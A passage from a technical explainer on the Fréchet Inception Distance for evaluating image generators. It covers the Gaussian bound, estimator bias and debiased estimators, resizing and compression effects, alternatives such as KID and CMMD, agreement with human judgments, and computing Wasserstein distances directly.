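The true squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them is not zero. The cheapest pairing sends every positive draw $Z$ from the Gaussian to +1 and every negative one to −1, at an average cost of

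$$\mathbb{E}\big(|Z|-1\big)^2=2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.40$$

With 2,048 independent features of this kind, the true squared distance would be about 828, and the formula would still give 0. The formula therefore puts no upper limit on the gap between the two. We can't infer the size of the gap in practice from this example, because no one expects Inception features to behave like coins.

Wu describes a result, published by Matthias Gelbrich in 1990, that the Gaussian formula never exceeds the true squared Wasserstein-2 distance between any two distributions. The two values are equal for Gaussians and for other pairs that share one elliptical shape and differ only in position and stretch, such as uniform distributions on two ellipsoids. If the means and covariances are exact, a positive FID therefore proves that the two feature distributions differ. They can also differ when FID is zero, because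 a zero value only requires their means and covariances to agree. In practice, researchers estimate the means and covariances from finite samples, and the estimation error alone can make FID positive.

### Damaging photographs in steps

To test the new measure, Heusel and colleagues damaged real photographs and checked whether FID rose with the damage. They computed the reference mean and covariance from all of CelebA and then spoiled 50,000 randomly chosen images from the same collection in six ways:

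| Damage | Levels |
|---|---|
| Blending with random noise | 0, 25, 50 and 75% noise |
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation of 0, 1, 2 and 4 |
| Five black rectangles at random positions | 0, 25, 50 and 75% of the image size |
| Twisting the image into a swirl | strength 0, 1, 2 and 4 |
| Turning random pixels black or white | 0, 10, 20 and 30% of pixels |
| Replacing faces with ImageNet photographs | 0, 25, 50 and 75% of the set |

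For comparison with FID, the Inception score was subtracted from its maximum, so that both measures should increase as the images get worse. FID rose at every step for all six kinds of damage. The converted Inception score fluctuated, stayed flat or fell.

The choice of dataset made it easy for FID to outperform the Inception score, which works poorly for faces. Replacing faces with photographs from 1,000 classes should even improve the Inception score, since the sample then covers more labels. FID does not have this problem, because any departure from the CelebA features worsens the FID.

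The test also does not show how FID compares different kinds of damage, such as a little blur with a little noise. Heusel and colleagues described the results as consistent with human judgement, but they used no human raters and assumed that more damage looks worse. That assumption is reasonable when even the mildest noise setting replaces a quarter of the image's intensity, but the results do not establish that FID can separate two good generators whose flaws are much harder to see.

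Later work did use human raters, but for audio and video. *Audio and Visual Quality Measurement Using Fréchet Distance* (Kilgour and Unterthiner, 2019) describes versions of FID that apply the same formula to features from audio and video networks. Raters compared 69,000 pairs of audio clips and 10,000 pairs of videos, and both measures correlated well with their judgements. The audio clips were recordings that had been artificially distorted, as the CelebA images had been.

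Heusel and colleagues then used FID for its original purpose, which was to evaluate their new training rule. With the rule, the FID of a WGAN-GP on bedroom photographs fell from 20.5 to 9.5, and that of an older type of GAN on CelebA fell from 21.4 to 12.5. They had also used FID to choose the learning rates and when to stop training, so from the beginning the measure helped select the models it scored. These scores are from 2017. The best ImageNet generators now have FIDs below 2, but FIDs from different datasets are not comparable.

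### Splitting an FID into directions

An FID of 15 gives no hint of what is different about the generated images. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, found a way to recover some of this information from the means and covariances that researchers already compute. They use the map $T$, which moves each real feature vector $x$ by $x-T(x)$. For a direction $w$ in feature space (a vector of length 1), they define its share of the FID as the average squared movement along it:

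$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x-T(x)))^2\big]=w^\top M w,\qquad M=\mathbb{E}\big[(x-T(x))(x-T(x))^\top\big]$$

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of a movement is the sum of its squared components along any full set of perpendicular directions. The shares of 2,048 such directions therefore add up to exactly the FID. The eigenvectors of $M$ are the most informative set, because the first has the largest share that any direction can have, the second the largest of those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each share also splits into a part due to the means and a part due to the covariances:

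$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\big(w^\top(\mu_r-\mu_g)\big)^2+w^\top(I-A)\Sigma_r(I-A)w$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

A direction can have a share of the FID even if the two sets have the same mean and variance along it. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.6 and −0.6, each feature accounts for 0.4 of the total of 0.8, because changing the correlation requires moving points along both axes.

Lee and Kim applied the method to a puzzle about Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text. With more denoising steps, its images score higher on ImageReward, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. But its FID gets worse when measured against COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Lee and Kim generated one image for each of 30,000 COCO captions at eight settings, from 15 to 50 steps.

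At 50 steps the FID was 14.6. One direction accounted for 24.0% of it, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%. If the FID were split evenly over 2,048 directions, each would account for about 0.05%.

Directions in feature space have no labels, so Lee and Kim interpreted them by writing opposing descriptions for 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to rank the real photographs from one description to the other. The difference in average Inception features between the top and bottom 10% gave a direction for each concept. The top direction in the FID was closest to the one for "composition simplicity". The generated images showed simpler scenes than the COCO photographs, often with a single object.

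This direction is almost parallel to the difference between the two means, which accounts for 85% of the direction's contribution to the FID. The mean term therefore makes up only about a fifth of the whole FID. The rest comes from the covariance term and is spread thinly over many directions. Along the second direction, which mixes brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting, the real and generated images had matching averages, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real ones.

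About two thirds of the rise in FID between 15 and 50 steps was along the top direction. With more steps, the average generated image moved further towards simple compositions and away from COCO. So individual images could have improved even though FID rose. Whether the higher FID should count against the model depends on whether the aim is to reproduce COCO's clutter or make pictures people like.

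Whether FID improves or worsens also depends on the reference set. Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with five more sets, generating images from each set's captions. Extra steps shifted the average features in a similar direction for every set. FID worsened against COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K (another set of captioned photographs), hardly changed against a set of images chosen for their looks, and improved against two sets of faces.

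The split into shares is exact, but the concept names for the directions are approximate. The best combination of concepts had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the top direction, where 1 would be a perfect match. The concept direction for composition simplicity alone accounted for 10.9% of the FID and about two fifths of the increase, both less than the top direction's shares. Lee and Kim repeated the analysis at 50 steps with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The top direction again matched composition simplicity best, though less closely (0.41), and had a share of 14.0%.

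## How far can an FID value be trusted?

Recent ImageNet generators often have FIDs within one point of each other. The same generator's FID can change by that much depending on how many images the researchers used, how they resized them and which file format they saved them in. Even a precise value depends on a Gaussian formula and on Inception's features, and it can contradict people's judgments of the images.

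### Too few images raise the FID

Nobody knows the true mean and covariance of a generator's features. Researchers estimate both from $n$ images, and the estimation error raises FID on average. For the mean term this takes one line to show. Let the estimated mean be $\mu_g+e$, where $e$ is the sampling error. Over many samples, $e$ averages to zero and has covariance $\Sigma_g/n$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\|\mu_r-\mu_g-e\|^2=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g}{n}$$

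Because the errors are squared, errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. A generator whose features vary more has a larger $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g$, so the extra term raises its estimate more.

*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) shows with one-dimensional Gaussians that this estimator bias can put two generators in the wrong order. In a version of that example with ten samples, the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Generator A matches this distribution exactly, while generator B has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.9. The true FIDs are 0 for A and 0.01 for B, but estimates from ten samples of each generator average 0.155 for A and 0.140 for B. B scores better because its narrower spread causes less sampling error.

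With many features, most of the error comes from the covariance term. Suppose the true FID is zero and the 2,048 features are independent, with variance 1 in both distributions. With 50,000 generated images and a known reference, the mean term adds about $2048/50{,}000\approx0.04$. The covariance term adds about $2048^2/(4\times50{,}000)\approx21$, because it combines small errors in about 2.1 million variances and covariances.

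The error is smaller for real Inception features, but still large enough to matter. CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same collection, so the FID between them should be close to zero. Bińkowski and colleagues measured an FID of about 8.1 with 10,000 images. With 25,000 images, real CelebA photographs scored 2.25 against other photographs from the same dataset.

They also built a more realistic example of a wrong ranking, with 2,048 features distributed roughly like Inception's. The true FIDs of two artificial generators were 1123.0 and 1114.8, so the second was better. From 50,000 samples, the average estimates were 1133.7 and 1136.2, and the order was wrong in every comparison across 100 repetitions. With 100,000 samples, it was right every time. The estimates at 50,000 had standard deviations of only 0.2 and 0.5, so repeating the measurement would not have revealed the error.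 These FIDs are hundreds of times larger than those of current generators and differ by less than 1%, so the example shows that a consistent reversal is possible, but not how often one happens.

Bińkowski and colleagues proved that FID has no unbiased estimator, so no formula can remove the bias completely. For example, if a generator returns one image with probability $t$ and another with probability $1-t$, the average of any estimate based on $n$ images is a polynomial in $t$, because the probability of each possible sample is a product of factors $t$ and $1-t$. The true FID includes a multiple of $\sqrt{t(1-t)}$, so no polynomial can equal it for every $t$.

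### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

A polynomial can still come very close to a square root, so a nearly unbiased estimate is possible. Chong and Forsyth, in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, use the fact that the largest part of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of generated images:

$$\mathrm{FID}_N\approx\mathrm{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{N}$$

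Plots of FID against $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of images, were nearly straight lines for four types of GAN, but their slopes $K$ were very different. A VAE behaved the same way. Two GANs with identical architectures, trained separately on the same faces, swapped FID rankings as $N$ changed. Using the same number of images for every generator therefore does not make a comparison fair.

Their remedy is to generate 50,000 images and compute FID on 15 samples of different sizes, each with at least 5,000 images. They then fit a line to FID against $1/N$, where $N$ is the sample size, and read off its value at $1/N=0$. The true value is unknown, so they tested the method by predicting the FID at 100,000 images, and the predictions were close to the measured values. They got steadier estimates by replacing the generator's random noise vectors with a Sobol sequence, a set of points that spreads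 more evenly than random draws.

Unlike FID, the Inception score is too low on small samples, because chance makes the class proportions less even. If a generator draws from $K$ equally likely classes and the classifier is always certain, the logarithm of the score for $N$ images is too low by about $(K-1)/(2N)$. With 1,000 classes, the score is about 10% too low for 5,000 images and 1% too low for 50,000. Chong and Forsyth show that this error also depends on the generator and that the same extrapolation works.

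### KID and newer estimators

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed a different measure, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which does have an unbiased estimator. KID is the squared MMD between Inception features, with the kernel

$$k(x,y)=\Big(\tfrac{1}{d}x^\top y+1\Big)^3$$

where $d=2048$. For $m$ generated feature vectors $x_i$ and $n$ real ones $y_j$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

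KID never pairs an image with itself, so the two images in each pair are independent and each average is unbiased at any sample size. For the CIFAR-10 training and test images, the KID estimates centred on zero even with small samples. The cubic kernel also makes KID sensitive to differences in skewness, which FID ignores.

KID has not replaced FID, and Chong and Forsyth suspect that its relatively high variance put researchers off. The two measures often agree. Bińkowski and colleagues scored eight GANs trained on bedroom photographs, with FIDs from 32 to 293, and KID ranked them in the same order. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues later compared 28 generators in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* and found that FID had a correlation of 1.00 with its extrapolated version and 0.98 with KID. Estimator bias is therefore mainly a concern when two generators have similar scores.

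For those cases there are now better estimators. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, worked out how fast the error shrinks when the features are exactly Gaussian and the reference mean and covariance are known. Leaving out constant factors, the errors for $d$ features and $n$ images are:

| Estimator | Error | Images needed for a fixed error |
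|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^2/n$ | $d^2$ |
| Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^3/n^2$ | $d^{3/2}$ |
| Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD) | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d$ |

For $d=2048$, $d^2$ is about 4.2 million and $d^{3/2}$ about 93,000. These figures show how much the choice of estimator can matter, but they are not recommended sample sizes because the rates leave out constants. Chen and colleagues also proved that no estimator can improve on RTD's rate.

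The simplest extrapolation splits $N$ images into groups of $N/3$ and $2N/3$, doubles the FID of the larger group and subtracts that of the smaller one. If the error in a group of $n$ images is $K/n$, the errors cancel, because $2\cdot\frac{3K}{2N}-\frac{3K}{N}=0$. VALE, a refinement, uses more groups to also cancel the $1/n^2$ part. RTD first makes a rough estimate of the covariance from a small batch of images. It then writes the effect of the remaining error as a series and estimates each term from products of independent batches, for much the same reason that KID leaves out self-pairs.

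Chen and colleagues tested these estimators on seven ImageNet generators with three feature extractors. The true FIDs were unknown, so they used estimates from 300,000 images as the standard. Even with that many images, the ordinary FID was sometimes noticeably too high. At 50,000 images, either RTD or second-order VALE had the lowest average error in every comparison. With Inception features, second-order VALE was as accurate with 10,000 images as the older extrapolation was with 50,000. Real features are not Gaussian, so the theorem does not strictly apply to these experiments, but the estimators still worked well.

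### Resizing and compression

All these estimators assume that the images reach the feature extractor undamaged. FID code first resizes them to 299 by 299 pixels, and the resizing method makes a surprising difference. When an image shrinks from 1,024 pixels across to 299, each new pixel covers more than three old ones in each direction. A sound method averages over all of them, but a filter of fixed width uses only the nearest few, which turns fine detail such as hair into jagged noise (aliasing).

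In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found this fault in the widely used TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of FID. Their main tests used FFHQ, a set of high-resolution photographs of faces, and StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on it. For the baseline, they used the Python image library PIL, whose bicubic filter adjusts its width correctly.

| Resizing method | Real photographs, against the same photographs resized with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2, with only its own images resized this way | StyleGAN2, with both sets resized this way |
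|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

Two copies of the same photographs, resized differently, can have an FID of more than 4, while the FID between StyleGAN2's faces and real ones is about 3. If researchers resize both sets with the same faulty method, the error is much smaller, but FID comes out slightly too low. Parmar and colleagues conclude that the aliasing from faulty resizing makes FID less sensitive to real differences. They also found that the choice of resizing filter could change which of several StyleGAN2 variants trained on 2,000 faces had the best FID, and which checkpoint of another model did.

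JPEG compression also changes FID. Parmar and colleagues saved FFHQ photographs at 256 by 256 pixels as JPEG files, at PIL's default quality of 75. The FID between these files and uncompressed copies was about 21, although the two sets looked almost identical. Compression improved the score of a StyleGAN2 trained on JPEG photographs of churches. Its FID fell from 4.00 with losslessly saved images to 3.48 with light JPEG compression, because the compressed images shared some of the training set's artefacts.

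KID changes in the same way, and so can any score computed after these steps. Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a program that uses an antialiased bicubic filter throughout. FID code enlarges images of 256 by 256 pixels, so aliasing is not a problem for them, but JPEG compression has a larger effect on smaller images.

### Does the Gaussian assumption matter?

Inception features do not follow a Gaussian. They are never negative, and in a typical image about 2% are exactly zero. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, also point out that features that let a classifier separate 1,000 classes should form many clusters. They applied three standard normality tests to the features of 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three rejected normality with p-values of practically zero.

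Mardia's test compares the kurtosis of the features with that of a Gaussian. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of each point's distance from the mean, after adjusting for the covariance. *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) reports a result 19,023 standard deviations from what a Gaussian would give. But that figure grows with the sample size. Working backwards through the test's formula gives a difference of about 15% between the kurtosis and its Gaussian value. The features are clearly not Gaussian, but the tests don't measure how often this makes FID rank generators wrongly.

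Jayasumana and colleagues also built a two-dimensional counterpart to the coin-toss example, with four clusters that moved apart while the overall mean and covariance stayed fixed. The Fréchet distance and its extrapolated version stayed at zero, while MMD kept rising.

Their proposed replacement, CMMD, is the squared MMD between features from CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. Inception learned from about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. CMMD uses a Gaussian kernel and multiplies the result by 1,000:

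$$\mathrm{CMMD}=1000\cdot\mathrm{MMD}^2,\qquad k(x,y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\cdot10^2}\Big)$$

In theory, this kernel can detect any difference between two distributions, while KID's cubic kernel detects only differences in the first three moments. The chosen width of 10 removes most of that advantage. The CLIP vectors have length 1, so two of them are at most 2 apart and the exponent is always between −0.02 and 0. The exponential is almost a straight line over such a short range, so CMMD is close to ten times the squared distance between the two average CLIP vectors. CMMD therefore barely changes when the generated images lose variety but their average CLIP vector stays the same.

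Jayasumana and colleagues report that the width had little effect on the overall trends, but Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that a poorly chosen width can greatly increase the number of images needed to detect a difference.

CMMD matched human judgments in a test where FID failed to. Jayasumana and colleagues took Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its images in steps, and made a worse version by stopping the refinement early. Raters compared images from both versions for 1,633 prompts.

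| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID, extrapolated | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for all four measures, so only CMMD matched the raters' judgment. Extrapolation removes most of the estimator bias, and KID does not use the Gaussian formula, yet both gave the same wrong result as FID. This suggests that Inception's features or the reference set caused the error.

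The reference set could well matter here. The measures compared the generated images with COCO photographs, and Lee and Kim found that extra steps moved another model's images away from COCO's cluttered scenes even as their predicted appeal rose. The reference set is a harder explanation to apply to a second experiment, in which Jayasumana and colleagues damaged real COCO photographs by encoding each one as a grid of codes, replacing some at random and decoding the result. Against the clean photographs, FID improved over the first few levels of damage, while CMMD worsened at every level.

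### Which generators do people find realistic?

A single pair of Muse models can't show how often FID disagrees with people. Stein and colleagues tested 41 generators with more than 1,000 paid participants. The generators were trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ or LSUN-Bedroom (bedroom photographs). Participants saw one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. From the 207,000 answers, the researchers calculated a human error rate for each generator, the share of images that people classified wrongly. A higher rate means more realistic images.

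Diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than any other type of generator on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, and about as often as GANs on FFHQ. Yet FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models. Across the three high-resolution datasets, the correlation between FID and human error rate was only −0.24. Perfect agreement would give −1, because a lower FID should go with a higher error rate.

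Human error measures only realism, whereas FID also depends on diversity, so FID might have been penalising diffusion models for low diversity. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by measuring the diversity within each class. GigaGAN was further from the diversity of the real photographs than most of the diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID than most of them. The researchers also found that participants did not mistake unusual photographs for fakes.

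They then kept the Fréchet formula and replaced the feature extractor:

| Feature extractor | Correlation with human error |
|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | −0.24 |
| CLIP | −0.49 |
| DreamSim, fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity | −0.52 |
| DINOv2 | −0.75 |

Changing the features improved the agreement far more than changing the estimator did. With Inception features, the correlation was −0.25 for the extrapolated FID and −0.19 for KID.

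Heatmaps of the image regions that most affected each distance suggest a reason. For FFHQ photographs, the most important regions for Inception were usually outside the face. DINOv2 responded to the main objects and the image's overall structure. The DINOv2 distance also reacts to diversity. One diffusion model's images fooled people more often with strong guidance than with weak guidance, but they were less varied and had a worse DINOv2 distance.

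This is good evidence that Inception was a poor choice of extractor for those generators, but weaker evidence that DINOv2 is the right one. Stein and colleagues picked the best of nine extractors using the same human judgements they then used to measure its success, and they calculated the correlations from 28 generators dating from 2023 or earlier. Jia and colleagues object to all such replacements, arguing that networks trained for recognition become insensitive to differences in texture and sharpness that people notice, and that reducing an image to one vector discards much of its local structure.

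DINOv2 distance is also no longer an independent measure when the generator itself uses DINOv2 features, much as ImageNet-pretrained components can improve a generator's FID. The sampling method in *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026), for example, had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine settings. In one of them, the generator worked in a space built on DINOv2 features, and two competing methods had a better CMMD (0.559 and 0.579 against 0.602). The paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure for that generator. Some researchers combine several feature extractors to depend less on any one of them.

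### Why researchers still report FID

*CADMA* (2026) describes FID as the dominant benchmark in image generation. Its main criticism of FID also applies to CMMD. Both metrics combine fidelity and diversity in one number, so a better score could come from an improvement in either.

FID is quick to compute and needs no human raters or extra training. In tests by Jayasumana and colleagues, the Fréchet distance took about 7 seconds for 30,000 images and MMD took 0.07 seconds, but for most generators, producing the images takes far longer than either. Researchers can also use FID to compare a new generator, at least roughly, with almost a decade of published results.

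FID detects many obvious faults. Jayasumana and colleagues accept Heusel and colleagues' finding that FID tracks simple damage such as blur and noise. They also found that FID improved steadily over the early steps of Stable Diffusion, when the images were still full of noise, and failed only in the last two steps. On CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found a strong correlation between FID and how often people misjudged whether images were real. A large difference in FID is therefore usually informative, but a small difference, or one between a GAN and a diffusion model, needs support from another measure.

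### What must match before two FIDs are comparable

A direct comparison requires the same:

- **Reference set**, including the number of images and whether they come from the training data or a held-out set.
- **Number of generated images.** Some papers use 50,000 and others 10,000.
- **Image size and resizing method**, for real and generated images alike. Mismatches can arise when one group publishes the mean and covariance of the real features and another prepares its generated images with different software.
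- **File format and compression.**
- **Feature extractor**, down to the exact weights and code.

The safest way to meet these conditions is to score both generators again with the same program. If the results are close, an extrapolated or debiased estimate can correct for the error that still differs between generators. Training also adds some variation. When Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 three times with identical settings, the FIDs typically varied by 0.1 to 0.2, so a difference of that size between two single training runs is not evidence that one method is better.

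## Why not compute the Wasserstein distance directly?

Without the Gaussian fit, the Wasserstein distance behind FID would also detect differences that leave the means and covariances unchanged. Researchers can compute it from two sets of images in several ways, but it needs far more images than FID does. When it is based on pixel differences, it also often gives blurred images a better score than sharp ones.

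### The cheapest transport plan

Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, introduce the distance with a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781. A worker has to shovel a pile of sand into a new shape with as little effort as possible. In the mathematical version the piles are two distributions, $p$ and $q$, and a transport plan $\gamma$ records how much mass moves from each point $x$ to each point $y$. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

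$$W_1(p,q)=\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\|x-y\|$$

The minimum is over all plans that start with exactly $p$ and end with exactly $q$.

For example, one distribution might have half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and another might have half at 1 and half at 3. Moving the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 1 to 3 covers distances of 1 and 2, an average of 1.5. Leaving the mass at 1 in place and moving the mass at 0 to 3 covers distances of 0 and 3, which also averages 1.5. No plan has a lower average, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.5. With squared distances, as in FID, the first plan averages 2.5 and the second 4.5, so only the first is optimal.

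A plan may also split the mass at a point. To turn a single point at 0 into {1, 3}, it has to send half of the mass to 1 and half to 3.

The Wasserstein distance shrinks gradually as two distributions approach each other, even if they never overlap. For one point at 0 and another at $\theta$, it is $|\theta|$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, $\log 2$, until the points coincide, so its gradient can't guide a generator toward the target. This difference was the original argument for the Wasserstein GAN.

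### The same distance as a gap between averages

A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between them: $|f(x)-f(y)|\le\|x-y\|$. The Wasserstein-1 distance is also the largest difference in average value that such a function can achieve:

$$W_1(p,q)=\max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f(y)]$$

Mathematicians call this the dual form and the transport problem the primal form. Half of the equality takes one line to prove. For any plan $\gamma$ and any 1-Lipschitz $f$,

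$$\mathbb{E}_p[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_q[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_\gamma[f(x)-f(y)]\le\mathbb{E}_\gamma\|x-y\|$$

so no function's gap can exceed any plan's cost. The harder half, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, says that the best function and the best plan meet at the same value. In the example, $f(x)=-x$ averages −0.5 on {0, 1} and −2 on {1, 3}. The gap is 1.5, which proves that the plans above were optimal.

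Other classes of functions give other distances. The general form is an integral probability metric:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(p,q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f(y)]\big|$$

If $\mathcal F$ contains all 1-Lipschitz functions, this is the Wasserstein-1 distance. If it contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, this is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any event. The class of functions defined by a kernel, with a limit on their size, gives MMD. Neural networks of a fixed architecture give a neural-net distance. A larger class can detect more kinds of difference, but with a finite sample it can also pick up more differences that are due to chance.

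### Four ways to compute it

The methods below return different quantities and require different amounts of computation. Here $n$ is the number of images in each sample and $N$ is the size of the training set.

| Method | What it returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | The distance between two samples | About $n^3$ operations |
| Sinkhorn | A smoothed version of that distance | About $n^2\log n$ operations |
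| Sliced projections | An average of one-dimensional distances | About $n\log n$ per direction, plus the projections |
| Semi-discrete solver | An approximate distance from the generator's whole distribution to the training set | $N$ comparisons per generated image, at every step |

**Exact matching.** For two samples of equal size, an optimal plan pairs each real image with one generated image:

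$$W_1=\min_\sigma\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-y_{\sigma(i)}\|$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all possible pairings. Peyré and Cuturi note that 70 images already have more than $10^{100}$ pairings, so trying them all is hopeless, but algorithms such as the Hungarian method find the best one without doing so. With 2,000 images, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, needed about 8 seconds, most of it to extract features. Going from 2,000 images to the 50,000 usual for FID multiplies $n^3$ by about 15,600.

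**Sinkhorn.** The second method adds a penalty to the transport problem:

$$W_{1,\varepsilon}(p,q)=\min_\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_\gamma\|x-y\|+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,p\otimes q)$$

Here $p\otimes q$ is the plan that pairs points at random, and a larger $\varepsilon$ brings the solution closer to it. In the example of {0, 1} and {1, 3}, every plan moves points an average distance of 1.5, so the penalty selects the random plan, which sends half of each point's mass to each destination.

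Sinkhorn's algorithm starts from a table with the entry $\exp(-\|x_i-y_j\|/\varepsilon)$ for each pair of images. It rescales the rows so that each has the right total mass, then does the same for the columns, and repeats until both are right. Graphics processors do these simple operations quickly, but the table for two sets of 50,000 images has 2.5 billion entries.

The penalised cost between a distribution and itself is not zero, so researchers usually subtract the two self-costs:

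$$S_\varepsilon(p,q)=W_{1,\varepsilon}(p,q)-\tfrac12W_{1,\varepsilon}(p,p)-\tfrac12W_{1,\varepsilon}(q,q)$$

This Sinkhorn divergence approaches the Wasserstein distance as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero and a form of MMD as $\varepsilon$ grows.

**Sliced projections.** In one dimension, the optimal plan is easy to find by sorting both samples and pairing them in order. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the images or their features onto many random directions, solves each one-dimensional problem this way, and averages the results. If the average covers all directions, the sliced distance, like the full distance, is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Its values are much smaller, though. If two distributions in $d$ dimensions differ only by a shift, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the squared length of the shift, and the squared sliced distance is that divided by $d$.

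**The semi-discrete solver.** The other three methods compare two finite samples, but a generator can produce as many images as anyone wants. Chen, Telgarsky and colleagues (2019), in *A Gradual, Semi-Discrete Approach to Generative Network Training via Explicit Wasserstein Minimization*, use this to compare the generator's whole distribution $q$ with the training images $y_1,\dots,y_N$. They need to find only one number, $\psi_i$, for each training image:

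$$\max_{\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\min_i\big(c(x,y_i)-\psi_i\big)\Big]+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\psi_i$$

where $c$ is the cost of a move. We can think of $\psi_i$ as a discount on moving to training image $i$. Each generated image goes wherever the cost minus the discount is lowest. The gradient for $\psi_i$ is $1/N$ minus the share of generated images that go to $y_i$, so the solver lowers the discount of a training image that attracts too many and raises that of one that attracts too few. At the optimum, every training image receives the same share.

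For example, let the generator's output be uniform between 0 and 1 and the training points be 0.2 and 0.6. With no discounts, the border between them is at 0.4, and the first point gets 40% of the output. Raising its discount to 0.2 above the other point's moves the border to 0.5. Each point then gets half of the output, and the average distance moved is 0.15.

The solver estimates the gradient from a fresh batch of generated images at each step (stochastic gradient ascent). The function is concave in the discounts, so it has no false peaks. The slowest part is comparing each generated image with the whole training set, so Chen, Telgarsky and colleagues start with a small subset, such as 1%, and enlarge it as the solver progresses.

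### How many images would it take?

All four methods use a finite set of real images in place of the real distribution. If the data fill a region of $d$ dimensions, with $d$ greater than 2, then the expected Wasserstein-1 distance between the distribution $p$ and a random sample $\hat p_n$ of $n$ points shrinks only as

$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(p,\hat p_n)\sim n^{-1/d}$$

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, credit this rate to R. M. Dudley, who proved in the 1960s that it is both an upper and a lower bound. The rate arises because $n$ points spread over a cube with sides of length 1 leave gaps about $n^{-1/d}$ wide, and mass in the gaps has to travel about that far to reach the nearest point.

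Halving the error therefore takes $2^d$ times as many images. For 32 by 32 pixel colour images, $d=3072$, so the factor is about $10^{925}$.

Real images do not fill that space, and Weed and Bach prove that the rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates of around 20 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA. But even at $d=20$, halving the error takes about a million times as many images, and using a thousand times as many reduces it by less than a third.

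Stanczuk and colleagues measured the error by drawing pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian, so that the true distance was zero. The measured distance was still large with 10,000 points in each sample. By extending the trend, they calculated that reducing the error to 0.1 would require more than $10^{20}$ points. This extrapolates far beyond their data, but it agrees with the proven rate.

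As with FID, repeating the measurement does not reveal the error, and the error does not cancel when researchers compare two generators. Stanczuk and colleagues took batches of real CelebA faces and measured their average distance to three other batches. The distance was 47.91 to a batch that repeated the average face and 39.44 to a batch of cluster centres, each a kind of average over similar faces. A batch of other real faces was farther away than either, so this measure would rank a generator that produces only the blurry average face above a perfect one.

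The same thing happens with a standard Gaussian in more than about 15 dimensions. Two independent draws are typically about $\sqrt2$ times as far from each other as either is from the mean, and in a small batch even the best matching cannot make up for that. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (2021) proves that in the extreme case, where the data are single numbers and each batch contains just one, a generator minimises the expected batch distance by always returning the median.

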